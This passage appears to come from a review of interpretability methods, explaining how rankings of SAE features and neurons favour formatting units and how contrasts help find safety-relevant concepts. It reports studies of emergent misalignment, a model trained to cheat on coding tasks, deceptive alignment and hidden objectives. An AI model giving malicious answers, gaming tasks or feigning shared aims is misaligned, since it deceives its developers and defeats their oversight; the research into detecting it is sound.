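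Nagilla and colleagues trained simple classifiers without the language model's activations to see how much the form of the text could explain. A classifier that used only the length, whether the reasoning section was closed and whether there was a boxed answer had an AUROC of 0.70. Another that used words and short phrases reached 0.84, and 0.83 after the researchers removed digits and words connected with the answer format. They also tried an existing SAE trained on ordinary text, but none of its features separated the classes well enough to qualify. The 50 features that differed most between the classes had a combined silhouette score of only 0.02.

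They conclude that the contrast mostly measures whether a solution is complete. Completeness clearly contributes, but the figure of 0.70 has an uncertainty of 0.20 either way, and the word classifier did well without the most obvious signs of a finished answer. Other differences in wording, topic or quality must also help to separate the classes. Completeness is part of what makes a solution good, so a feature for it would be relevant, although the label "good reasoning" would be misleading. The experiments used single training runs and didn't include an SAE trained on similar solutions that weren't selected by reward, so they can't show how much of the 0.79 comes from that selection.

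### Several prompts instead of one

Researchers usually try to reduce the skew by making the comparison more specific. Templeton and colleagues required a feature to be active on every positive prompt and, often, inactive on the negative ones. They sometimes had Claude write the prompts to vary the wording.

The two requirements remove different units. A feature for the word "alone" fails if one of the positive prompts expresses the idea in other words. A feature for commas may be active on all the positive prompts, but a single negative prompt with a comma excludes it. Negative prompts were especially useful with images, where some features were strongly active whatever the picture showed. After the researchers excluded features that were active on a picture of Taylor Swift, the top features for a picture of the Golden Gate Bridge were for the bridge, San Francisco and its phone numbers,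 landmarks, and nature trails.

The method doesn't rule out cues that all the positive prompts share and all the negative ones lack. If Claude writes every positive prompt in the same style, a feature for that style can pass. The requirements can also exclude the right feature. A feature that is active on 90 percent of texts about the concept has only a 35 percent chance of being active on all of ten independently chosen prompts. If the SAE has split the concept into narrower features, each would be even less likely to pass, because it covers only some of the prompts. Requiring features to be active on only most of the prompts would keep more of the right ones, but also more irrelevant ones.

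### Minimal pairs

Another approach is to compare texts that differ as little as possible. *Neuron-Level Linguistic Selectivity in LLMs via Minimal Pairs* (2025) applied it to Qwen3 with two existing sets of sentence pairs, each with one acceptable and one unacceptable sentence. An example would be "The keys are on the table" and "The keys is on the table". The study scored each neuron by how reliably its activation on the last token distinguished the two sentences, then averaged the scores in each layer.

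Distinctions of syntax and word form were strongest in early layers, while those involving concepts, or both syntax and meaning, were strongest in the middle and later layers. A researcher looking for concepts should therefore look beyond the early layers, even with well-matched texts. But an average over all the neurons in a layer doesn't show what the few highest-ranked ones do.

Minimal pairs remove nearly all differences in length, layout and topic, but the two sentences still differ in how likely they are, and ungrammatical sentences are usually less likely. A neuron that responds to any surprising text could therefore score well on many kinds of pairs. The sentences also differ in the changed word, although using many pairs with different words makes this less important.

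The method also cancels anything that the two sentences share. In a pair about keys, a unit for household objects would score zero, as it should in a search for grammar units. In a search for a broad idea, this could hide a relevant unit if the edited sentence still suggests the idea. Reasoning is hard to remove by changing one word, so researchers would need longer rewrites, which bring back differences in style.

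### Removing what every question has in common

The remedies described so far change the texts. Chen, Dejl and Toni (2025), in *Identifying Query-Relevant Neurons in Large Language Models for Long-Form Texts*, instead compared the neurons that Llama-2-7B used for hundreds of multiple-choice questions. For each question, they computed every neuron's attribution to the correct answer and kept a group of high-scoring neurons. They gave less weight to neurons that appeared in many of these groups, using almost the same rarity weight that Yang and colleagues used for SAE features. They then took at most 20 neurons for each question and removed any that appeared in more than 30 percent of all groups. This left an average of about 13 neurons for questions on school subjects and 15 for questions in different languages.

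The removed neurons promoted the kind of tokens that often fill discovery lists. One promoted "in", "and" and "to", another promoted commas and brackets, and others promoted the answer letters B and C. The answer-letter neurons appeared because the questions were multiple choice, so a contrast between ordinary texts would probably not have found them. Another removed neuron promoted the names of months. It may well be irrelevant to most of these questions, but anyone studying how a model represents dates would want to keep it.

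To test the selection, Chen and colleagues changed the neurons' activations and divided the average effect on the question they were selected for by the average effect on unrelated questions. Removing the common neurons raised this ratio in every test:

| Questions | Change to neurons | Ratio with common neurons | Ratio without them |
|---|---|---|---|
| School subjects | doubled | 2.8 | 4.4 |
| School subjects | set to zero | 1.8 | 5.6 |
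| Languages | doubled | 10.4 | 41.2 |
| Languages | set to zero | 8.5 | 36.0 |

The remaining neurons are clearly more specific, but some improvement was likely because neurons that contribute to many questions are also the most likely to affect unrelated ones. The ratio doesn't show whether the removed neurons were unimportant, and the model may need them for every answer, much as GPT-2 and Llama-3.1-8B need the signal along PC1.

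The choice of questions also determines which neurons count as common. Chen and colleagues used questions from six subjects, and 18 percent were on biology. A neuron that contributed only to biology questions could therefore never reach the 30 percent limit. With three equally large subjects, biology would make up 33 percent, and the rule would remove a neuron that contributed to every biology question.

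### Filtering by label

Researchers can also keep the scores unchanged and filter the labels, for example by asking a language model to discard any label about generic formatting. This takes little effort and removes entries such as "line breaks" or "commas in lists" without new comparison texts. It also requires no assumption about how common formatting is in each set.

But the filter depends on the accuracy of the labels. Lin and colleagues describe four features in Gemma-2-2B with nearly identical labels about conditional language and uncertainty. Their entropies range from 1.4 bits (roughly equivalent to equal influence from 3 tokens) to 5.1 bits (34 tokens). A filter based on the labels would treat all four alike, although the one with the lowest entropy may respond to little more than a particular word. The labels for the plural neurons that Arora and colleagues found didn't mention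 grammar, so a filter would keep those neurons by mistake.

Filtering out units whose labels mention grammar or layout may discard a neuron the researcher needs, such as one that helps the model make a verb agree with its subject. Filtering also can't recover concept units that ranked too low to be labelled. Someone who labels 100 features and discards 80 would do better to continue down the ranking than to treat the remaining 20 as the most important concepts.

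### When a contrast finds the concept

Comparing two sets of texts can reveal semantic features when the sets already have much the same form. Templeton and colleagues found a feature for security vulnerabilities by training a linear classifier on feature activations for a small set of secure and vulnerable code examples. Both sets were code, so features for code in general did little to distinguish them. The vulnerability feature was also active on images of people bypassing security measures, which is strong evidence that it doesn't depend on a particular piece of syntax.

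Lin and colleagues compared how often features were active in reasoning texts and in ordinary chats, both in the same chat template. The 212 features that were at least 100 times as frequent in the reasoning texts had an average entropy of 5.56 bits, compared with 5.05 for the whole dictionary. This contrast did not favour features that depend on a single word, but the entropy doesn't show whether the selected features represent reasoning or only its style.

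The SAE matters as well as the texts. Wang and colleagues looked for features for five kinds of reasoning, including planning and backtracking (abandoning one approach and trying another). They scored each feature by how often it was active on one kind of reasoning, minus its highest rate on any other kind or on general text. They chose each feature and its detection threshold before testing it on rewritten passages. Each rewrite removed either the reasoning or the words typical of it, such as "wait", and kept the other.

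The temporal SAE, which processes one token at a time, detected reasoning best on the original passages. After the researchers removed the typical words, its backtracking feature and that of the other token-level SAE each detected backtracking in fewer than 5 percent of the passages. The feature from Mean-Chunk, the SAE trained on averages over longer passages, detected it in 66 percent and mostly did not activate on passages that had only the words. Although this feature detected backtracking across many different wordings, it missed about a third of the rewritten passages, so it might well have failed the stricter test that Ma and colleagues used.

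## What does the skew mean for finding safety-relevant concepts?

A researcher who can describe a concept can look for it by writing texts that contain it and comparing them with texts that don't. This is often impossible in safety research, because nobody may have noticed the behaviour that matters yet. The researcher then has to read through the list, and each line-break unit near the top makes them more likely to stop before reaching something important.

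### Known and unknown concepts

Peng and colleagues use this distinction to explain why studies of SAEs disagree about their value. In the tasks where SAEs do badly, the researcher supplies the concept. For example, Kantamneni and colleagues (2025) used 113 classification tasks, such as deciding whether a name belongs to a basketball player. Classifiers trained on SAE features did no better than classifiers trained directly on Gemma-2-9B's activations. Similarly, in AxBench's tests of 500 concepts, logistic regression on the activations and asking a language model both detected concepts better than SAE features did. One likely reason is that an SAE's reconstruction can't contain more information about a text than the original activations, and usually contains less.

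Someone who wants to detect deception, and has good examples of it, can skip the list and train a classifier on the activations. The skew then matters little, although the classifier can still pick up a difference in layout between the deceptive and non-deceptive examples.

The tasks that SAEs do well at involve finding an unknown concept. Movva and colleagues (2025) looked for properties of headlines that predict how many people click on them. Their SAE produced more hypotheses that were statistically significant than topic models or prompting a language model did, and human raters found the hypotheses more helpful. A related study looked at the kind of human judgments that developers use to train chat models. It found that people often preferred toxic responses and often rejected responses that emphasised environmental sustainability, patterns that few people would have thought to test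 for.

Peng and colleagues argue that unreliable features do less harm in this kind of work. Once a label suggests a concept, the researcher can look for the concept in the texts themselves and ignore the feature. This guards well against false leads, but it doesn't help when the skew pushes a feature too low in the ranking for anyone to label it.

Clicks and human judgments also give the researcher a contrast for ranking features, but someone who wants to know whether a model has an undesirable goal usually has no such measure. Peng and colleagues accept that some researchers may consider known concepts the more important problem, and that SAEs are improving on that problem too. In safety research, the problems of known and unknown concepts overlap, because people already know that models can flatter users but may not know what else a particular model does.

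### Features that researchers went looking for

Templeton and colleagues found features in Claude 3 Sonnet for security vulnerabilities, backdoors in code, lying, power-seeking, sycophancy (flattering or agreeing with users), bias and dangerous material. These were known concepts, and the team found the vulnerability feature with a contrast instead of a list of the most active features. They also showed that changing the activations of such features changed what the model wrote.

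They warn against reading much into the existence of these features, because a model can know about lies without being able to lie, or be able to lie without doing so. A feature that is active throughout a novel about a con artist may represent deception very well and still give no evidence that the model deceives anyone. Removing every formatting feature from a discovery list would not solve this problem.

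Weng, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Safe-SAIL*, searched more systematically for four known subjects (pornography, politics, violence and terrorism) in Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, a small chat model. They had a language model rewrite each query so that it left out the concept and kept everything else as similar as possible. For $n$ pairs, let $C_i = 1$ if a feature is active on query $i$ and $D_i = 1$ if it is active on the rewritten version. A feature had to exceed a threshold on both of these measures:

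$$\text{precision} = \frac{\sum_i C_i}{\sum_i C_i + \sum_i D_i}, \qquad \text{recall} = \frac{\sum_i C_i}{n}$$

A feature active on every text has a recall of 1 but a precision of 0.5, so any precision threshold above 0.5 excludes it. The team ended up with 1,758 labeled safety-related features across five layers.

Some of these features still respond to structure. Weng and colleagues examined three features on the addresses of 20 adult websites and found that one responded to the content while the other two tracked the form of the address. A rewrite that leaves out the subject will usually leave out the address too, so comparing the pairs can't show which of them a feature responds to. On one of the sites, all three features were nearly inactive, even though the model confidently classified it as an adult site.

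The number of safety features also depended heavily on which SAE was used. The table shows results for SAEs with about 20,000 features, all trained on the MLP output of the same middle layer.

| Active features per token | Reconstruction error | Safety features found |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.0346 | 366 |
| 200 | 0.0191 | 1,160 |
| 500 | 0.0125 | 775 |
| 1,000 | 0.0061 | 264 |
| 2,000 | 0.0004 | 0 |

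The SAE with the best reconstruction had no safety features that passed. Weng and colleagues suggest that safety concepts occupy a small part of what the model represents, and that an SAE that can use many features at once represents that part with fewer of them. This fits the finding that rare concepts often get no feature. The team trained these SAEs on queries and answers about the four subjects, so SAEs trained on ordinary text would probably have even fewer safety features.

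The labels are rough. For the SAE with 1,160 safety features, the correlation between a feature's real activity and the activity predicted from its label averaged only 0.29. Weng and colleagues ran causal tests on just a few features and describe the tests as preliminary. Their database also leaves out deceptive alignment, in which a model appears to share its developers' aims while pursuing others. Deceptive alignment would be much harder to study with rewritten queries, because an honest model and a deceptive one could produce the same words.

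### Ranking features by what training changed

When nobody can write texts for a concept, researchers can get the contrast by comparing the model before and after a change. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) used this approach at OpenAI in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*. In emergent misalignment, a model trained on one narrow kind of bad answer starts giving malicious answers to unrelated questions. Betley and colleagues (2025) discovered the effect by training GPT-4o on insecure code. The OpenAI team also produced it with incorrect advice on subjects such as health, law and car maintenance.

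They trained an SAE with 2.1 million features on a middle layer of GPT-4o. They then ran the original model and the retrained ones on the same 44 test prompts and scored each feature by

$$\Delta_i = \bar{f}_i^{\,\text{after}} - \bar{f}_i^{\,\text{before}}$$

where the bars are averages over all tokens except those in the system message. For the final ranking, they averaged this score over nine misaligned models.

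The team then ran a causal test on the 1,000 features with the largest increases, adding each one's direction to the original model's activations. They kept the 40 that produced the most misaligned answers, adjusted the strength for each so that at most 10 percent of answers were incoherent, and selected the ten with the strongest effect. Subtracting these ten directions from the misaligned models made their answers less malicious. This result is more convincing than the effect of adding the directions, because the team had selected the features for that effect.

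The feature with the strongest effect ranked tenth by increase in activation. Wang and colleagues call it the "toxic persona" feature because it is most active on quotations from morally questionable characters. Three features for sarcasm ranked 31st, 55th and 89th, and the other six ranked between 249th and 573rd. All ten were in the top 0.03 percent of the dictionary, but a reader would have found only one of them in the first 20 entries and four in the first 100.

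Even so, features for ideas ranked much higher here than in most lists sorted by activation. Both models processed the same text, so a comma feature that behaved the same way before and after training would score zero. Two different sets of texts can never be matched this closely. But the score reflects everything that training changed. Nine features increased more than the toxic persona feature, and none of them was among the ten with the strongest effect on misalignment.

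These features would also have been easy to mislabel. Many of them track a property of a long passage, but are often most active on tokens with no obvious connection to that property. For example, in one passage that strongly activates a sarcasm feature, a highlighted token is a comma. Someone who looked only at individual tokens might have misclassified the feature.

The researchers had chosen the 44 prompts to bring out the misbehaviour, so they already knew what they were looking for. They then repeated the ranking using only the texts on which they had retrained the models. The toxic persona feature and the three sarcasm features were still in the top 100, so someone who read through all 100 could have found them without knowing about the misbehaviour. The causal test, however, still required a behaviour to measure.

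The toxic persona feature also gave early warning, becoming more active when only 5 percent of the training data was incorrect and the usual test found no misaligned answers. It also became more active in a model that was trained to cheat on coding tasks and scored zero on that test. This suggests that a feature found through one problem can help detect another.

Wang and colleagues describe their case as relatively easy. The misbehaviour was obvious and simple to reproduce, and the training was short and narrow, so features related to the misbehaviour were likely to be among those that changed most. A broader audit may have to uncover a problem that nobody has identified, as in the study by Marks and colleagues (2025) of a model with a hidden objective. Ordinary post-training changes a model in many ways, so a feature for one unwanted tendency could rank far below 573rd.

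### Two maps of the safety neurons

Other researchers have looked for the neurons that make a model respond safely, but disagree about where they are. *Finding Safety Neurons in Large Language Models* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2024) compares models before and after safety training. *Understanding and Enhancing Safety Mechanisms of LLMs via Safety-Specific Neuron* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) looks for neurons that matter whenever a model processes a harmful query.

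| | Chen and colleagues | Zhao and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Meaning of "neuron" | one unit in an MLP | one row or column of any weight matrix, in attention or MLP |
| Ranking or selection rule | change in activation after safety training | large effect on a layer's output for every harmful query |
| Share selected | 3 to 6 percent of MLP neurons | under 1 percent of parameters |
| Location | mostly late layers in Llama 2 7B and Mistral 7B, first and last layers in Gemma 7B | first several layers, with 77 percent in attention in Llama 2 7B Chat |

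Much of this disagreement comes from the methods. Chen and colleagues considered only MLP neurons, and their safety training adjusted only the MLPs, so they couldn't have found anything in attention. Zhao and colleagues considered both but measured them differently. For the MLP they calculated the change in a layer's output, while for attention they used the change in the attention weights as an approximation. If these two quantities have different typical sizes, a single threshold will favour one of them, and the figure of 77 percent partly reflects that choice.

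Zhao and colleagues also did not use harmless queries when they selected neurons, so a neuron that matters for every query could qualify. Chen and colleagues have a similar problem, because about 15,000 of their neurons also appeared when they trained a model to be helpful and ranked neurons by the same rule. "Safety neuron" may therefore be too narrow a name for many of the neurons in both studies.

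Both teams have causal evidence that their neurons can make a model safer, so both maps may be partly right. Chen and colleagues copied the activations of their top 20,000 neurons from a safety-trained model into a version without that training. This recovered more than 90 percent of the safety-trained model's performance on a safety test, while copying random neurons from the same layers had no effect. Zhao and colleagues trained only their selected neurons on examples of refusals, which cut the average success rate of attacks on Llama 3 8B from 65.5 to 2.0 percent.

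The top of Chen and colleagues' list looks much like other discovery lists. They checked which tokens each top neuron in Llama 2 7B promotes and found none related to safety. One neuron promotes closing brackets, another conjunctions and line breaks, and a third food-related words. A reader who judged these neurons by their labels would probably discard them, although they belong to a group with a large effect on safety.

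The scoring rule may explain some of this. The safety training multiplied each neuron's activation by a learned factor. With a factor of 1.1, a neuron with a typical activation of 10 changes by 1, while one with a typical activation of 1 changes by 0.1. The score uses the raw change, so neurons with large activations have an advantage here too. Chen and colleagues tested the neurons in large groups, so their tests don't show whether the bracket neuron contributes to safety or ranks high only because its activations are large.

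### A test of the rankings

Eswar, Seth and colleagues (2026), in *Faithfulness to Refusal*, tested the ranking rules. They used each rule to rank the rows of the attention and MLP weight matrices, where each row produces one number in a layer's output. For each rule, they then set the 30 percent of rows ranked least important to zero and measured the model's perplexity. A good rule should pick rows the model doesn't need.

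The table gives results for Llama 3.1 8B. Integrated gradients and layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) are attribution methods. LRP passes credit for the output back through the network one layer at a time. The middle column shows how closely a ranking based on 8 texts agreed with one based on 128.

| Rule | Rank correlation, 8 and 128 texts | Perplexity after removal |
|---|---|---|
| Weight size times input size | 0.9998 | 360,083 |
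| Mean activation | 0.994 | 139,874 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.965 | 98 |
| LRP | 0.913 | 830 |
| Integrated gradients and LRP combined | 0.945 | 66 |

The first two rules gave nearly the same ranking with either number of texts, but removing the rows they rated least important destroyed the model's ability to predict text. The attribution rankings were less stable but far more accurate. A low mean activation is evidently poor evidence that a row is unimportant. A list that comes out the same each time, as Chen and colleagues' did over five training runs, shows only that the score measures something consistently. Their copying experiment is much better evidence. Delisle and Tan found the reverse problem in TopK SAEs, where features with large ablation effects often failed to recur.

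Eswar and colleagues then tested whether the rules could find rows connected with refusal. For harmful requests and matched harmless ones, they measured how much each row affected the model's preference for opening an answer with words like "Unfortunately" rather than "Sure". They then removed rows that discouraged refusal specifically on harmful requests. When they used the attribution methods to choose the rows, Llama 3.1 8B Instruct refused 82 to 95 percent of harmful requests about hate and crime, and at most 8 percent of the matched harmless ones. Before the change, it had refused 49 percent of the harmful requests about hate. When they removed random rows from the same layers, refusals in these two areas averaged about 27 percent, so the choice of rows within a layer mattered.

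Ranking by mean activation didn't increase refusals in any of the five areas tested. At most one in 10,000 of its top rows differed strongly in importance between harmful and harmless requests, compared with 2 to 9 percent of the top rows under the attribution methods. A list of the most active units can therefore contain very little of what a safety researcher wants. The comparison isn't entirely fair, because ranking by mean activation didn't use the contrast between harmful and harmless requests, and some of the difference may come from that contrast instead of from attribution.

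The selected rows aren't specific to harm either. After the change, the model refused 57 to 88 percent of a set of harmless questions that sound dangerous, up from 30 percent. Its accuracy on arithmetic problems fell by 22 to 34 percentage points for hate and crime. The team chose the rows using the opening words of answers, which are also a surface cue, and the classifier that counted refusals is sensitive to those words too. But refusals also increased on a separate benchmark with 45 categories of harmful request, which makes it less likely that the model had only learned to sound like it was refusing.

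Two attribution methods that both increased refusals chose almost entirely different rows. Of all the rows in the top 1 percent of either list, only 3 to 6 percent were in both. Many different sets of rows can therefore produce the same behaviour, and a unit missing from one list may still matter. This could also help explain why the two maps of safety neurons differ.

The new lists don't settle where refusal is, though, and they are only weak evidence against Zhao and colleagues. In Llama 3.1 8B, 77.6 percent of LRP's top rows were in the two matrices that feed the MLP's neurons, and about 15 percent were in attention. But those two matrices contain about two thirds of all the rows that the study ranked, so the top rows are only slightly more concentrated there than randomly chosen rows would be.

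### When a formatting token carries the meaning

A unit active on formatting tokens may represent more than formatting. Researchers who remove formatting units from a list assume otherwise, but *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* (Minder, Dumas and colleagues, 2025) gives a good reason to doubt this assumption. The paper compares Gemma 2 2B before and after it was trained into a chat model, using a crosscoder, a relative of the SAE that reads both models' activations and gives each feature two directions, one for rebuilding each model's activations.

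If a feature is useful only for the chat model, its direction for the base model should shrink to almost nothing. Minder and colleagues rank features by

$$\Delta_j = \frac{1}{2}\left(1 + \frac{\|d_j^{\text{chat}}\| - \|d_j^{\text{base}}\|}{\max(\|d_j^{\text{chat}}\|,\ \|d_j^{\text{base}}\|)}\right)$$

which is 1 for a feature that only the chat model uses and 0.5 for one with equally long directions. With the original training method, which penalises the lengths of the directions, this ranking was misleading. The penalty could shrink a direction to zero even though the base model represented the same concept. BatchTopK training, which limits how many features are active without penalising length, mostly avoided the problem.

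To test the ranking, they took 3,176 features from the top of the BatchTopK list, added their contributions to the base model's activations in one layer, and ran the rest of the chat model on the result. They then measured how much the predictions still differed from the chat model's own. Adding the higher-ranked half of the features removed 50 percent of the difference over the second to tenth tokens of a reply, compared with 6 percent for the lower-ranked half. The top of this list therefore contains features that matter for how the chat model begins its answers.

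Many of these features represent specific ideas. One is strongly active on "When were you scared?" and much less active on "When are people scared?", so it seems to track questions about the model's own experiences. Another is active when the user states something false. Several features for refusal have different triggers. One responds to requests for harmful instructions, while another responds to a prejudiced remark about a nationality but not to a request for dangerous instructions.

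Forty percent of the features specific to the chat model are active mainly on template tokens, which mark where the user's message and the model's reply begin and end. These tokens include ordinary line breaks. Features like these look structural by the usual tests.

To test whether these tokens matter, Minder and colleagues used the chat model's activations on template tokens and the base model's activations everywhere else. This brought the predictions at least as close to the chat model's as adding the higher-ranked half of the features did. At the start of a reply, a handful of formatting tokens accounts for about half of the difference between the two models. The experiment replaced whole activation vectors, so it shows that the information at these positions matters but not which features carry it. It also covered only the middle layer of one small model.

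Information may collect at these tokens because the markers that open the model's turn come after the whole of the user's message, so attention can gather what the user is asking for before the model writes its first word. Minder and colleagues cite Leong and colleagues (2025), who found that refusal depends on information gathered at template tokens. A feature that represents "this request is harmful" could therefore be active on the same token in every conversation where it appears.

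A filter can allow for this by checking both the proportion of a feature's activity that is on one token and the proportion of that token's occurrences on which the feature is active. Suppose that a sample contains 1,000 conversations with one reply each, and that a feature is active only on the marker before the reply in 30 of them, all with harmful requests. A test that checks only the first proportion will class it as a formatting feature, because all of its activity is on one token. But it is active on only 3 percent of these markers, and a feature for the marker itself would be active on nearly all of them. Voita and colleagues required both proportions to be at least 95 percent for their token detectors, so this feature wouldn't have qualified. Ma and colleagues used only the first proportion, measuring how much of a feature's activity came from 30 tokens.

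Labels need the same care. A language model given ten passages in which the feature is active on the same marker may well label it "start of the model's reply", especially if the inactive examples are ordinary web pages without markers. If the inactive examples are instead conversations with the same markers and harmless requests, the formatting no longer separates the two groups, so the label has to describe what the requests in the active examples have in common.
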